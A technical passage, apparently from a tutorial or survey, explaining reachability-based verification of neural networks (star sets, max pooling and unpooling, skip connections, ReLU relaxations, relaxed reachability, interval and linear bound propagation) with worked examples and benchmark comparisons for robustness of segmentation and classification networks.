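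The fourth pixel's input value is fixed, but its logit depends on α₂ because it shares a window with the third pixel. Both pixels' labels would change if α₂ exceeded 0.4. This threshold is exact because every layer here is affine.

In general, finding a pixel's smallest margin requires solving a linear program (LP), which minimises a linear function under linear constraints. The variables are the coefficients, so their number depends on m and not on the number of pixels. Here each coefficient has its own range, so the solution sets each one to the end of its range that gives the smaller margin.

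### Skip connections

*NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes reachability for networks whose layers form a single chain, where each layer's output set is the next layer's input set. A skip connection breaks this chain, so the verifier has to keep the star set from the encoder and join it to the one from the decoder.

The two sets normally have different numbers of generators, because each unstable ReLU along the longer path can add one. Stuart and Duggirala describe two ways of stacking them. The first preserves the coefficients by stacking the two centres, then the two generators that belong to each coefficient αᵢ. Where a coefficient exists only in the decoder set, the verifier fills the encoder half of the generator with zeros. The joint set uses the decoder's constraints, which already include the encoder's. This join is exact, although the sets being joined may already be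 over-approximations.

The second way gives the encoder set new coefficients and copies the old constraints onto them. Each half of the stacked array still has its correct set of values, but the combined set no longer captures the dependence between the halves.

The loss shows up in the four-pixel network if a skip connection carries the original image forward. At the first pixel, the decoder value is 0.7 + 0.5α₁ and the skipped value is 0.8 + α₁. Let a final 1 × 1 convolution compute the object logit as twice the decoder value minus the skipped value. With shared coefficients this is

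2(0.7 + 0.5α₁) − (0.8 + α₁) = 0.6

The changes cancel, so the pixel is robust against a background logit of 0.3. If the skipped value becomes 0.8 + γ₁, with γ₁ between −0.2 and 0.2, the logit is 0.6 + α₁ − γ₁. The verifier then computes a range of 0.2 to 1.0, which includes 0.3, so the pixel is unknown. The result is still sound, but it includes impossible cases where the first pixel is bright on one path and dark on the other.

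In principle, fresh coefficients also produce more generators. If the encoder set has k₁ generators and the decoder set k₂, the joint set has k₁ + k₂, compared with k₂ if the coefficients are shared. Stuart and Duggirala nevertheless use renaming for efficiency, because many generators end up all zeros and they can drop those. Dropping them may not require renaming, since a verifier could record which coefficient each remaining generator belongs to and pair them up at the join. The number of distinct coefficients can't exceed the total number of generators remaining in the two sets, so sharing would never need more generators than renaming. Some of the voxels that Stuart and Duggirala report as undecided may be undecided because of the renaming.

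When a network adds the two arrays instead of stacking them, the verifier adds their centres and adds the generators that share a coefficient.

### Max pooling

Star sets are harder to propagate through max pooling because the position of the largest value in a window may differ from one image in the set to another. If the four-pixel network used max pooling, the step would be exact for the first window, because 0.8 + α₁ never falls below 0.6 and is therefore always the output. In the second window, which holds 0.1 + α₂ and 0.1, the larger value depends on the sign of α₂.

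*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* gives an exact method and an approximate one. The exact method splits the set into one part with the added constraint α₂ ≥ 0 and pooled value 0.1 + α₂, and another with α₂ ≤ 0 and pooled value 0.1. Both parts then go through the remaining layers, and a pixel is robust only if the verifier proves its label in both.

In this example the third and fourth pixels are no longer robust. Their object logit reaches 0.3 when α₂ = 0.2 and ties with the background logit. Splitting introduced no approximation, so the loss of robustness comes from the network itself. Average pooling halves a change in one of the two pixels, whereas max pooling passes it on in full when that pixel is the larger.

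Each output of a 2 × 2 max pooling layer may have four candidates for the maximum, so a star set can split into as many as 4⁴ = 256 parts when the output has 2 × 2 values in one channel. For 32 × 32 values, the worst-case bound is 4^1,024.

The approximate method keeps a single set. It replaces the uncertain maximum by a new coefficient β with the constraints

β ≥ 0.1 + α₂, β ≥ 0.1, β ≤ 0.3

where 0.3 is the largest value that anything in the window can reach. The new generator has a 1 at this output and zeros elsewhere, and the centre and the old generators become zero there. For a 2 × 2 window the method adds one coefficient and up to five constraints, four from the values in the window and one for the upper limit.

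The constant upper limit is loose. At α₂ = −0.2 the true maximum is 0.1, but β may be as large as 0.3. The tighter limit β ≤ 0.2 + 0.5α₂ is also sound, since it equals the true maximum at both ends of the range and lies above it in between. The verifier gets this limit automatically if it rewrites the maximum as 0.1 + ReLU(α₂) and uses the standard triangular approximation of a ReLU. The same rewriting works for any max pooling layer and needs three ReLUs for each 2 × 2 window.

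Before applying either method, the verifier must find which windows have more than one candidate, and for this it needs the range of every value. The ImageStar paper estimates that finding exact ranges for an array of 224 × 224 × 32 values would take about ten hours at 0.01 seconds per LP (two LPs for each of the 1.6 million values come to about nine). The verifier therefore first computes rough ranges from the limits on the coefficients alone, which rules out most candidates, and solves LPs only for the rest. Even so, in a test on the image classifier VGG19 with one coefficient, the five max pooling layers and the ReLU layers took most of the time, while the convolutional and fully connected layers were very quick.

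Designers can avoid the problem by choosing other layers. Tran and colleagues report that segmentation networks with average pooling, transposed convolution and few ReLU layers were accurate and easier to verify. Some of their evidence comes from images of several handwritten digits, which are much simpler than street scenes. Switching to average pooling might reduce accuracy more on street scenes.

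### Max unpooling

Some decoders reverse max pooling directly. SegNet, an encoder-decoder network described in *Incorporating Depth into both CNN and CRF for Indoor Semantic Segmentation* (2017), does this by unpooling. In max unpooling, the encoder records the position of the maximum in each window. The decoder puts a value back at that position and fills the rest with zeros, which later convolutions smooth out.

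If the maximum is at the same position for every image in the set, unpooling is linear and therefore exact. Otherwise the output can jump. In the second window of the example, max pooling followed directly by unpooling gives (0.1 + α₂, 0) when α₂ is positive and (0, 0.1) when it is negative. As α₂ crosses zero, a value of 0.1 moves from the third pixel to the fourth. Max pooling alone has no such jump, because the two candidates are equal when α₂ is zero.

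The exact method still works, provided that each part of a split set keeps its own record of positions. Within a part, every position is fixed. The approximate method is in a worse situation, since its single set covers images with different positions. If the value that the decoder restores is a non-negative β, a sound choice is to let the two outputs u₃ and u₄ take any values with

u₃ ≥ 0, u₄ ≥ 0, u₃ + u₄ = β

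This set includes both real outcomes, (β, 0) and (0, β), and also (β/2, β/2), which the network never produces. In this way, one uncertain maximum in a 2 × 2 window can become four uncertain values in the decoder. Tumlin and colleagues list max unpooling among the layers that NNV supports, so NNV can analyse such networks, but a transposed convolution avoids the problem.

The recorded positions also form an implicit skip connection, because they depend on the encoder's values and hence on the same coefficients as the values the decoder restores. A verifier that lets the positions vary independently of the restored values loses this dependence, just as it would if it renamed the coefficients.

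### Boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra

A box gives each value its own interval. A zonotope has a centre and generators like a star set, but each coefficient has its own range and no constraint links coefficients. A polyhedron here is a list of linear inequalities on the values themselves.

| Set | Affine layer | Range of one value | Adding a linear constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | about two passes, usually not exact | read off directly | usually not exact |
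| Zonotope | one pass for the centre and each generator, exact | sum of absolute generator entries | usually not exact |
| Star set | one pass for the centre and each generator, exact | two LPs in general | one new row in P, exact |
| Polyhedron | exact but can be very expensive | two LPs in general | one new inequality, exact |

A box loses the dependencies between values at the first convolution. In the example with kernel (1, −1), the second and third outputs were 1.0 − α₂ and 0.5 + α₂, whose sum is always 1.5. The box keeps only the intervals [0.8, 1.2] and [0.3, 0.7], so a later layer that adds the two outputs gets [1.1, 1.9]. With a zonotope or a star set, that layer gets exactly 1.5. The four-pixel proof would have succeeded with boxes, because no layer in that network combines two values that depend on the same coefficient.

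Star sets and polyhedra can represent the same bounded sets. Any polyhedron can be written as a star set with a zero centre, one generator for each value, and the polyhedron's inequalities applied to the coefficients. An affine layer changes only a star set's centre and generators, whereas a polyhedron's inequalities must be rewritten in terms of the new values. If the layer merges values, as pooling does, the old ones must be eliminated first. The alternative is to list the polyhedron's corners and map each one, but even a box with 20 free pixels has 2²⁰, or about a million, corners. Tran, Yang and colleagues identify converting between inequalities and corners as a main obstacle to the polyhedron method. On 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, their polyhedron method timed out on most, while exact analysis with star sets finished on all 45 for both properties they tested.

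If every pixel has its own range and all layers are affine, a zonotope and a star set describe the same reachable set, and either can give the range of a value by simple addition. They differ once a constraint links coefficients. For example, with α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0.2, the sum of the first and third pixels in the four-pixel image is at most 1.1, while a zonotope that keeps the two original ranges gives an upper bound of 1.3. Such constraints may come from the attack model, but in most networks they first appear at a ReLU, where the new coefficient depends on the old ones.

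## ReLU layers and relaxed reachability

In most networks, a ReLU layer is the first place where a star set can stop being exact. How the verifier handles each unit depends on the lower bound l and upper bound u of the unit's input over the set. If l is at least zero, the ReLU changes nothing. If u is at most zero, the output is always zero, and the verifier writes zeros at that position in the centre and in every generator. Both steps are exact. Only for an unstable ReLU, with l below zero and u above it, must the verifier either split the set or approximate the unit.

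### Exact reachability by splitting

Take a network with one input a between −1 and 1. Its first layer computes a and a + 1 and applies a ReLU to each. Its second layer computes

x = 3 + ReLU(a) − 2.5·ReLU(a + 1)

and applies another ReLU, so the output is y = ReLU(x). Let y be the logit of a rival class at some pixel, and let the original class have the constant logit 3.2. The pixel is robust if y stays below 3.2.

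The unit a + 1 ranges from 0 to 2, so it is stable. The unit a is unstable, so the verifier splits the set at a = 0. Where a is positive, x equals 0.5 − 1.5a and ranges from −1 to 0.5. Where a is negative, x equals 0.5 − 2.5a and ranges from 0.5 to 3. Only the positive part has an unstable unit in the second layer, so the verifier splits that part again at a = 1/3.

| Part of the input | Output y | Range of y |
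|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ a ≤ 0 | 0.5 − 2.5a | 0.5 to 3 |
| 0 ≤ a ≤ 1/3 | 0.5 − 1.5a | 0 to 0.5 |
| 1/3 ≤ a ≤ 1 | 0 | 0 |

The rival's logit never exceeds 3, so the pixel is robust.

*Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method for fully connected networks, and *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* extended it to images. Splitting a star set takes little computation. If Vᵢ is the row of generator entries for unit i, and cᵢ is its entry in the centre, the part where the unit's input is positive gets the extra constraint −Vᵢα ≤ cᵢ. The other part gets the constraint Vᵢα ≤ −cᵢ, and its value at position i is set to zero.

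Exact analysis is difficult because n unstable units can produce up to 2ⁿ parts, although the example has two unstable units and only three parts. The count also depends on the perturbation dimension. Within one layer, each unstable unit cuts the space of coefficients along a flat boundary. Forty such cuts divide a line (one coefficient) into at most 41 pieces and a plane (two coefficients) into at most 821. With 40 or more coefficients, the limit is 2⁴⁰, about a trillion. Exact analysis is therefore far more plausible when one coefficient darkens a whole image than when every pixel varies freely.

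Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tested exact analysis on the ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU units. For one of these networks it produced 421 sets, against a worst case of 2³⁰⁰. They also looked for the largest change to all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit under which they could prove that the label stays the same. On a network with only 140 ReLU units, exact analysis proved this for changes of up to 0.0058, then ran out of memory because there were too many sets. On four larger networks, with 250 to 4,000 units, it hit the one-hour time limit.

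Parallel hardware helps because each part can be solved separately. One ACAS Xu proof took 790 seconds on one core and 80 seconds on ten. But one more unstable unit can double the work, which cancels the gain from doubling the cores. VeriVITAL's *Star Set Reachability*, part of the NNV documentation, also suggests cutting the input set into smaller pieces so that fewer units are unstable in each. That is practical with five inputs, but not when thousands of pixels vary freely.

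When exact analysis does finish, it can also identify the inputs that violate a property, because every output set still uses the original coefficients. In the network with 421 sets, 60 violated one of the properties tested, and the verifier computed the complete set of inputs responsible in about a second. For a segmentation network, the same procedure would identify, for each pixel, exactly which altered images change its label.

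### One new coefficient and three constraints

The approximate method, which NNV calls approx-star, keeps a single set. At each unstable unit it replaces the output by a new coefficient β and requires

β ≥ 0, β ≥ x, β ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

where x is the unit's input. On a graph of output against input, these constraints enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Two of its sides are the ReLU curve itself, and the third is the straight line joining the ends of the curve. The triangle's area is ½·|l|·u.

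The triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the curve. For the neuron in the earlier over-approximation example, whose input runs from −3 to 1, the triangle has an area of 1.5 and the parallelogram an area of 3. The triangle also excludes negative outputs, so it decides the case that the parallelogram could not, where the rival class had a logit of −0.5.

In the star set, the verifier writes zeros at position i in the centre and the old generators, adds a generator with a single 1 at that position, and appends three rows to the constraints:

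- −β ≤ 0
- Vᵢα − β ≤ −cᵢ
- β − sVᵢα ≤ s(cᵢ − l), with s = u/(u − l)

For the neuron −1 + α with α between −2 and 2, the last row becomes β ≤ 0.5 + 0.25α, as in the ImageStar paper. This row is worth checking when implementing the method from the 2019 paper, because the printed algorithm gives its right-hand side as ul(1 − cᵢ)/(u − l), which does not follow from the inequality the row should encode. In this example it would require β ≤ 0.25α − 1.5, which is at most −1 and contradicts β ≥ 0. The star set would then be empty and would pass every safety check.

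The relaxation adds one coefficient and three constraints for each unstable unit, so the star set grows linearly. If every pixel of a 64 × 84 image varies, the star set starts with 5,376 coefficients and 10,752 constraints. After 2,000 unstable units, it has 7,376 coefficients and 16,752 constraints, whereas splitting could have produced 2²⁰⁰⁰ sets.

Relaxed analysis fails to prove some true properties. Using approx-star, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proved 14 of 17 ACAS Xu properties that exact analysis had proved. Approx-star took 6 to 14 seconds per property on one core, while exact analysis took 6 to 1,481 seconds on 90 cores. On the digit network with 140 units, approx-star could prove the label for pixel changes of up to 0.0048, so exact analysis proved it for changes at least 20% larger.

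The ImageStar paper reports a similar comparison on VGG19 with a perturbation of one coefficient. Exact and approximate analysis both proved the network robust in eight of twelve cases. In one of these, exact analysis took 1,770 seconds and approximate analysis took 197. In the other four cases, exact analysis found the network not robust and approximate analysis returned "unknown", as in Pal's tests on VGG16.

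An unknown result from approx-star can still lead to a counterexample. The verifier can take the α values of a violating point, build the corresponding image and run the network on it. The image may not violate the property, because the β values may not match what the network computes there. According to *Verification Methods*, VeriVITAL's user guide for NNV, the tool's entries in the annual verification competition start by sampling random inputs and run reachability analysis only if none of them violates the property.

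### Why the bounds matter

The triangle depends on l and u, and finding them exactly takes two LPs per unit, one to minimise the input and one to maximise it. Returning to the small network, approx-star replaces ReLU(a) by β, with β ≥ 0, β ≥ a and β ≤ 0.5 + 0.5a. The second-layer unit is then

x = 0.5 − 2.5a + β

Solving an LP with the constraints included gives a range of −1 to 3, which is also the true range. The minimum occurs at a = 1 and β = 1, and the maximum occurs at a = −1 and β = 0.

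There is a much cheaper way to get bounds. The verifier takes the range of each coefficient separately and adds up the worst cases:

lower estimate = c + the sum of min(vᵢ·loᵢ, vᵢ·hiᵢ) over all coefficients

Here loᵢ and hiᵢ are the ends of the range of coefficient i, and vᵢ is its generator entry at this unit. The upper estimate uses max instead of min. Computing the estimates takes one pass over the generators and no LP. With a between −1 and 1 and β between 0 and 1, the estimated range of x is −2 to 4. The value −2 comes from a = 1 and β = 0, which the constraint β ≥ a excludes.

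| Bounds on x | Upper side of the triangle | Area | Highest y | Verdict on the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 3, from LPs | 0.75(x + 1) | 1.5 | 3 | robust |
| −2 to 4, estimated | 0.67(x + 2) | 4 | 3.33 | unknown |

Each estimated bound is off by only 1, but the area more than doubles because it depends on the product of the two bounds. The last two columns assume that the verifier solves an LP for the output y in both cases. With the estimated bounds, the LP returns 3.33 rather than 4 because its constraints still limit x to at most 3. However, 3.33 exceeds the original class's logit of 3.2, so the pixel becomes unknown.

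Loose bounds can also make a stable unit look unstable. A unit computing x + 1.5 has a true range of 0.5 to 4.5 and needs no approximation. Its estimated range is −0.5 to 5.5, so without an LP the verifier adds an unnecessary triangle relaxation, coefficient and generator.

Tran, Yang and colleagues describe how NNV uses these estimates to avoid unnecessary LPs, as it does for max pooling. A unit whose estimate stays on one side of zero is stable, so approx-star solves LPs only for the rest. This loses no precision, but the number of LPs can still be very large in a segmentation network. If a decoder layer has 64 channels of 128 × 128 values and 5% of its units remain, then at two LPs per unit there are about 105,000 LPs to solve, which takes 17 minutes at 0.01 seconds each, for one layer of one image. The real time would probably be longer, since each unstable unit in earlier layers makes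 the LPs larger.

### Relaxed reachability as an algorithm

Relaxed reachability, which Tran and colleagues introduced together with their segmentation work, saves time by skipping some of these LPs as well. The user chooses the share to skip, the relaxation factor. If ρ is that factor, the verifier does the following at each ReLU layer:

1. It estimates the range of every unit from the coefficient ranges alone.
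2. It settles the units whose estimate does not cross zero.
3. It ranks the other units by how much a tight bound is likely to help.
4. It solves LPs for the share 1 − ρ at the top of the ranking.
5. It builds the triangles, using LP bounds where it has them and estimates everywhere else.

With 1,000 candidate units and ρ = 0.8, the verifier solves LPs for 200 units, or 400 LPs instead of 2,000. The LPs within a layer are independent, so they can run in parallel. At ρ = 0 the method is the same as approx-star. At ρ = 1 it solves no LPs in ReLU layers, but it still uses triangles, and the later check of the pixel margins can still use LPs.

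The ranking decides which units get the better bounds, and the obvious rules use the estimates from the first step. Ranking by range puts the units with the largest u − l first. Ranking by area uses ½·|l|·u, the area of the triangle that the verifier would otherwise use. The two rules can order units differently. For example, a unit with an estimate of −0.1 to 8 has a range of 8.1 but an area of only 0.4, while a unit with an estimate of −3 to 3 has a range of 6 and an area of 4.5. Ranking by area picks the second unit, and ranking by range picks the first, although its triangle is already so thin that better bounds would barely change it.

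A verifier could also rank individual bounds, so that a unit might get an LP for its upper bound and an estimate for its lower one. Choosing units at random gives a baseline for judging any rule. Tumlin and colleagues use both the range and area rules in their evaluation of the latest version of NNV. Their "relax-star-range-50" method ranks by range and skips half of the LPs.

None of these rules accounts for where a unit's output goes. A unit with a large triangle in a channel that hardly affects the logits gets an LP before a unit with a small triangle that feeds directly into the narrowest margin. In a classifier with a single margin to prove, a verifier could weight the area by the unit's influence on that margin. A segmentation network has thousands of pixels with different margins, so the right weights are less clear.

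### Soundness and the order of the sets

Skipping LPs cannot produce a false proof, because the estimated range contains the true range, and a triangle built on a wider range contains the ReLU curve over the narrower one. Every true output therefore stays inside the computed set at every layer.

The same reasoning puts the three methods in order:

relaxed star ⊇ approx-star ⊇ exact reachable set

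Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) state this order in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, which is about explaining classifiers. The left-hand inclusion follows layer by layer. If the relaxed set contains the approx-star set before a ReLU layer, then the bounds computed on the relaxed set, whether by LP or by estimate, are at least as wide as those computed on the approx-star set. Wider bounds give larger triangles, so the relaxed set still contains the approx-star set after the layer. If relaxed reachability proves a pixel robust, approx-star would too, provided that both runs finish and use the same test on the logits.

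Two relaxed runs with different factors don't have to be nested in this way. In a deep network, the estimates in later layers depend on which LPs the verifier skipped earlier, so the rankings can differ between runs. A run at ρ = 0.5 may solve an LP for a unit that a run at ρ = 0.2 leaves with an estimate. The lower factor should usually give the tighter set. A user who has results from both runs can combine them, because each run is sound and a pixel is robust if either run proves it.

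### How looseness grows with depth

Approx-star loses precision even with perfect bounds, because it treats each unit separately. Consider two inputs a and b, each between −1 and 1, and a first layer that computes a + b and a − b. Both units range from −2 to 2. The next layer computes

z = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b) − 2.5

The two ReLU outputs never add up to more than 2, so z is at most −0.5 and the ReLU that follows it always returns zero.

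The triangles give β₁ ≤ (a + b + 2)/2 and β₂ ≤ (a − b + 2)/2, so β₁ + β₂ can be as large as a + 2, which reaches 3 at a = 1. At a = 1 and b = 0, both coefficients may be 1.5, although the real outputs are both 1. Approx-star therefore computes that z can reach 0.5 and treats a dead unit as unstable.

If the verifier skips the LPs for z, it lets β₁ and β₂ both be 2 and estimates that z can reach 1.5. The area of the triangle for z then grows from 0.625 to 1.875.

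| Method | Upper bound on z | Highest output after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | −0.5 | 0 |
| Approx-star | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Relaxed, no LPs | 1.5 | 1.125 |

The next layer multiplies this spurious signal by its weights and computes bounds on a set that is already too large, so even an exactly solved LP returns a range that is too wide. Wider ranges make more units appear unstable, and each of these adds another triangle relaxation.

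Solving an LP in an early layer helps more than solving one in a late layer because it tightens the bounds in all later layers. It is also faster, since the constraint matrix is still small. NNV uses one relaxation factor for the whole network. A factor that rises with depth might make better use of the same number of LPs, though the first layers of an encoder-decoder network are also among the largest.

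### What relaxing costs in practice

The clearest published comparison of the three methods uses networks unrelated to segmentation. Tumlin and colleagues ran exact star, approx-star and range-based relaxation (factor 0.5) on two ACAS Xu properties, with 20 instances each, and on 50 instances of a reinforcement-learning benchmark, with a time limit of 900 seconds per instance.

| Benchmark | Method | Proved | Violated | Unknown | Timed out | Mean time (s) |
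|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, property 3 | exact | 8 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 58.23 |
| | approx-star | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0.69 |
| | relaxed | 1 | 2 | 17 | 0 | 0.30 |
| ACAS Xu, property 4 | exact | 9 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 83.99 |
| | approx-star | 9 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0.90 |
| | relaxed | 1 | 2 | 17 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Reinforcement learning | exact | 32 | 15 | 1 | 2 | 5.36 |
| | approx-star | 32 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 0.14 |
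| | relaxed | 32 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 0.08 |

On property 3, relaxation saved 0.39 seconds per instance but lost nine out of ten proofs, which is not a worthwhile trade for a network this small. The ACAS Xu networks have six hidden layers, so the looseness can accumulate from layer to layer, and their properties cover wide input ranges, which probably makes many units unstable.

On the reinforcement-learning benchmark, relaxation lost no proofs and nearly halved the time. Exact analysis found violations in 15 of the 18 instances that approx-star had not proved, so a sound method could have proved at most three more. The 32 instances that approx-star proved evidently had enough margin to tolerate looser bounds.

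The 58-second mean for exact analysis must exclude its nine timeouts, which at 900 seconds each would alone bring the mean over 20 instances to 405 seconds. Neither approx-star nor relaxed star timed out, so this doesn't affect the comparison between them.

In 2026, Tumlin and colleagues used area-based relaxation, again with a factor of 0.5, on a small residual network (one with skip connections that add arrays) for handwritten digits. It proved all 25 test images robust at each of four perturbation sizes up to 8/255, so skipping half of the LPs lost no proofs. The mean time rose from 6 seconds at ε = 1/255 to 35 seconds at 8/255, presumably because more units became unstable. They did not report running approx-star on this network, so the time saved is unknown.

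*Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) compares approx-star with relaxation factors of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 on networks that classify graphs. On a benchmark of cascading power-grid failures, all three factors gave the same number of proofs as approx-star and ran 2 to 9 times faster. On a dataset of protein graphs, the relaxed runs kept most of the proofs, and a factor of 0.5 matched approx-star for perturbations up to 0.01 and halved the running time.

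### When relaxing pays

The possible speed-up depends on the share s of the analysis time spent on LPs at ReLU layers. If all LPs take equally long, a relaxation factor of ρ makes the analysis 1/(1 − sρ) times faster. With s = 0.9, a factor of 0.5 gives a speed-up of 1.8 and a factor of 0.9 gives 5.3. With s = 0.3, even a factor of 0.9 gives only 1.4. The formula is rough, since it allows a speed-up of at most 2 at ρ = 0.5, where the ACAS Xu runs became 2.3 and 3 times faster. But it fits the finding of Tran and colleagues that relaxing significantly shortens verification when ReLU layers dominate the analysis time, in both classifiers and segmentation networks. Relaxing the ReLU layers will save little time where most of it goes into LPs for max pooling or into moving thousands of generators through convolutions.

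Relaxation does not save memory either. Every unit that the verifier treats as unstable still adds a generator the size of the layer, and a relaxed run may add more generators than approx-star because some stable units look unstable without an LP. A network that runs out of memory under approx-star is therefore unlikely to fit after relaxation.

The other condition is that the margin must be wide enough for the proof to hold under the looser bounds. Margins vary a great deal within one segmented image, so relaxation rarely loses every proof. Pixels deep inside an object may stay robust at a high relaxation factor while those along its edges become unknown. If the unknown pixels all lie on boundaries, where proofs are hard to get anyway, the faster relaxed run may be all the user needs. NNV's relaxation factor defaults to zero, but its segmentation tutorial uses 0.5 for the digit images.

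If too many pixels are unknown, the natural next step is to rerun the analysis with a lower relaxation factor. The rerun can skip ReLU units that no unknown pixel depends on, but it must include those that unknown pixels share with pixels already proved. If the network is shallow and the unknown pixels form a few small clusters, this could remove most of the LPs. It would remove far fewer in a U-Net, where each output pixel depends on a large part of the image.

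## Interval, zonotope and linear bound propagation

Relaxed reachability still uses star sets but solves fewer LPs. Many verifiers avoid LPs almost entirely by propagating simpler descriptions of the set through the network, such as an interval or a pair of linear bounds per value. Abstract interpretation is the theory behind both these methods and star reachability.

### Abstract interpretation

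Abstract interpretation is a method from program analysis for proving facts about every run of a program. To apply it to a neural network, the verifier picks a family of shapes, called an abstract domain, and encloses the perturbation set in one of them. Each type of layer has a rule that takes one shape and returns another, which must contain the layer's output for every point in the first. The shape after the last layer therefore contains the whole reachable set.

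It is therefore enough to prove soundness once for each type of layer. If the rules for convolution, ReLU and upsampling are each sound, so is the analysis of any network built from these layers.

Star sets are one such domain. Their affine rule is exact, and their ReLU rule encloses each unstable unit in the triangle described earlier. Relaxed reachability keeps the domain but uses bounds that take less computation in the ReLU rule, while exact analysis uses lists of star sets as its shapes. A verifier can also combine domains. For example, the tool nnenum uses three types of zonotope together with star sets, according to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022).

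### Intervals

Interval bound propagation keeps a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each value. For an affine layer with matrix W and constant b, the rule is

l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b  and  u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

where W⁺ holds the positive entries of W and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. A ReLU turns [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)], which is the exact range for a single unit. The whole analysis takes about as much work as two ordinary passes through the network, however many pixels vary and however many logits there are.

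Interval propagation does not track how values depend on shared inputs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a two-layer example. Two inputs a and b lie between −1 and 1, the first layer computes a + b and a − b, and the second adds the results. The output is 2a, so it lies between −2 and 2. Intervals give [−2, 2] for each first-layer value and then [−4, 4] for their sum, because they allow b to be 1 in one value and −1 in the other. A linear bound keeps both values as expressions in a and b, so the b terms cancel and the range is exact.

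The loss compounds with depth. The same study split a verification run across two graphics processors, using intervals for some hidden layers where the single-processor version used linear bounds. On digit classifiers with layers of 256 units, the two versions agreed to within rounding error for two layers, but their lower bounds differed by up to 5.6 for four layers and up to 792 for six. All the bounds were sound, but a difference of 792 is larger than any realistic logit margin.

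### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps the dependence on shared coefficients, so its affine rule is exact. The early tool AI2 handled a ReLU by cutting the zonotope at zero and joining the pieces into a single zonotope again. DeepZ, a later method, uses a formula for each unstable unit instead. If x is the unit's input, the output becomes

s·x + μ + μe, with s = u/(u − l), μ = −ul/(2(u − l)) and e between −1 and 1

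The new coefficient e adds a generator. For an input from −3 to 1, s = 0.25 and μ = 0.375, which gives the parallelogram from the earlier single-neuron example. The result is again a zonotope, so finding the range of a value still does not require solving an LP.

### Linear bounds

DeepPoly and CROWN, which Müller and colleagues describe as mathematically equivalent, enclose each unstable ReLU between two straight lines:

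t·x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ s(x − l), with the slope t anywhere from 0 to 1

The upper line is the top side of the triangle, and the lower line replaces the triangle's two lower sides. A common choice for the lower line's slope t is 1 if u is larger than |l| and 0 otherwise, which gives the smaller area. For the input from −3 to 1, the area between the lines is 2, compared with 1.5 for the triangle and 3 for the parallelogram. According to *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), CROWN amounts to solving the LP relaxation greedily. An LP over the triangles is therefore at least as tight as CROWN when both use the same bounds on the hidden units.

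We can compare the rules by adding a ReLU after the first layer. The output is then ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b), the sum used earlier to show how looseness grows with depth.

| Method | Lowest output | Highest output |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 2 |
| Intervals | 0 | 4 |
| Zonotope | −1 | 3 |
| Linear bounds, t = 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Linear bounds, t = 1 | −2 | 3 |
| Triangles with LPs | 0 | 3 |

The linear bounds match the LP result if t is 0. The interval method gives the loosest upper bound, but its lower bound is tighter than the zonotope's because a zonotope includes negative outputs that no ReLU can produce. A verifier that runs both the interval and zonotope methods can keep the tighter bound on each side.

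### From a margin back to the input

A verifier can compute linear bounds forward or backward through the network. In forward mode, it bounds each value above and below by linear functions of the input. In backward mode, it starts from the quantity it wants to bound and replaces it, layer by layer, with a linear function of the previous layer.

Let r₁ = ReLU(a + b) and r₂ = ReLU(a − b) as above, and let a pixel have the logits

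road = 3.5 + r₁  and  wall = 2r₁ + r₂

The network labels the pixel "road" when a and b are zero. A backward proof takes three steps:

1. Subtract the logits. The margin is 3.5 − r₁ − r₂.
2. Replace each ReLU by a line. For a lower bound on the margin, a ReLU with a negative coefficient needs its upper line, and one with a positive coefficient needs its lower line. Here r₁ ≤ 0.5(a + b) + 1 and r₂ ≤ 0.5(a − b) + 1, so the margin is at least 1.5 − a.
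3. Take the worst case over the input. With a at most 1, the margin is at least 0.5, and the pixel is robust.

Intervals on the hidden units would allow r₁ + r₂ = 4 and a margin of −0.5. Comparing the logits' separate ranges also fails, even if they are exact, because the range for "road" (3.5 to 5.5) overlaps the range for "wall" (0 to 4).

The last step minimizes the final bound w·x + d over an ε-perturbation of the original image x₀. The minimum is w·x₀ + d minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w.

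Skip connections are straightforward to handle in backward propagation. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) extended the method from simple chains of layers to general computational graphs. When two paths lead back to the same array, the algorithm adds their coefficients before propagating further back. In a U-Net, the contributions through the skip connection and through the decoder therefore combine at the encoder, and opposite effects can cancel. The verifier does not have to match generators, which it must do when joining two star sets.

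### Counting the starting rows

In backward mode, each margin is one row of coefficients. For every pixel to have its own proof, the verifier needs a row for each pixel and each rival class:

rows = h × w × (L − 1)

| Image | Classes | Starting rows |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 84 | 11 | 53,760 |
| 720 × 960 | 12 | 7,603,200 |

A row has one coefficient for every value in the current layer. Xu and colleagues give the running time as proportional to K·r, where K is the number of outputs and r is the time for an ordinary pass, and conclude that this cannot scale to training on datasets with 200 or 1,000 classes. Verifying one image can use more rows than training, which repeats the computation for every image in every epoch, but even the small digit image needs 54 times as many rows as a 1,000-class problem.

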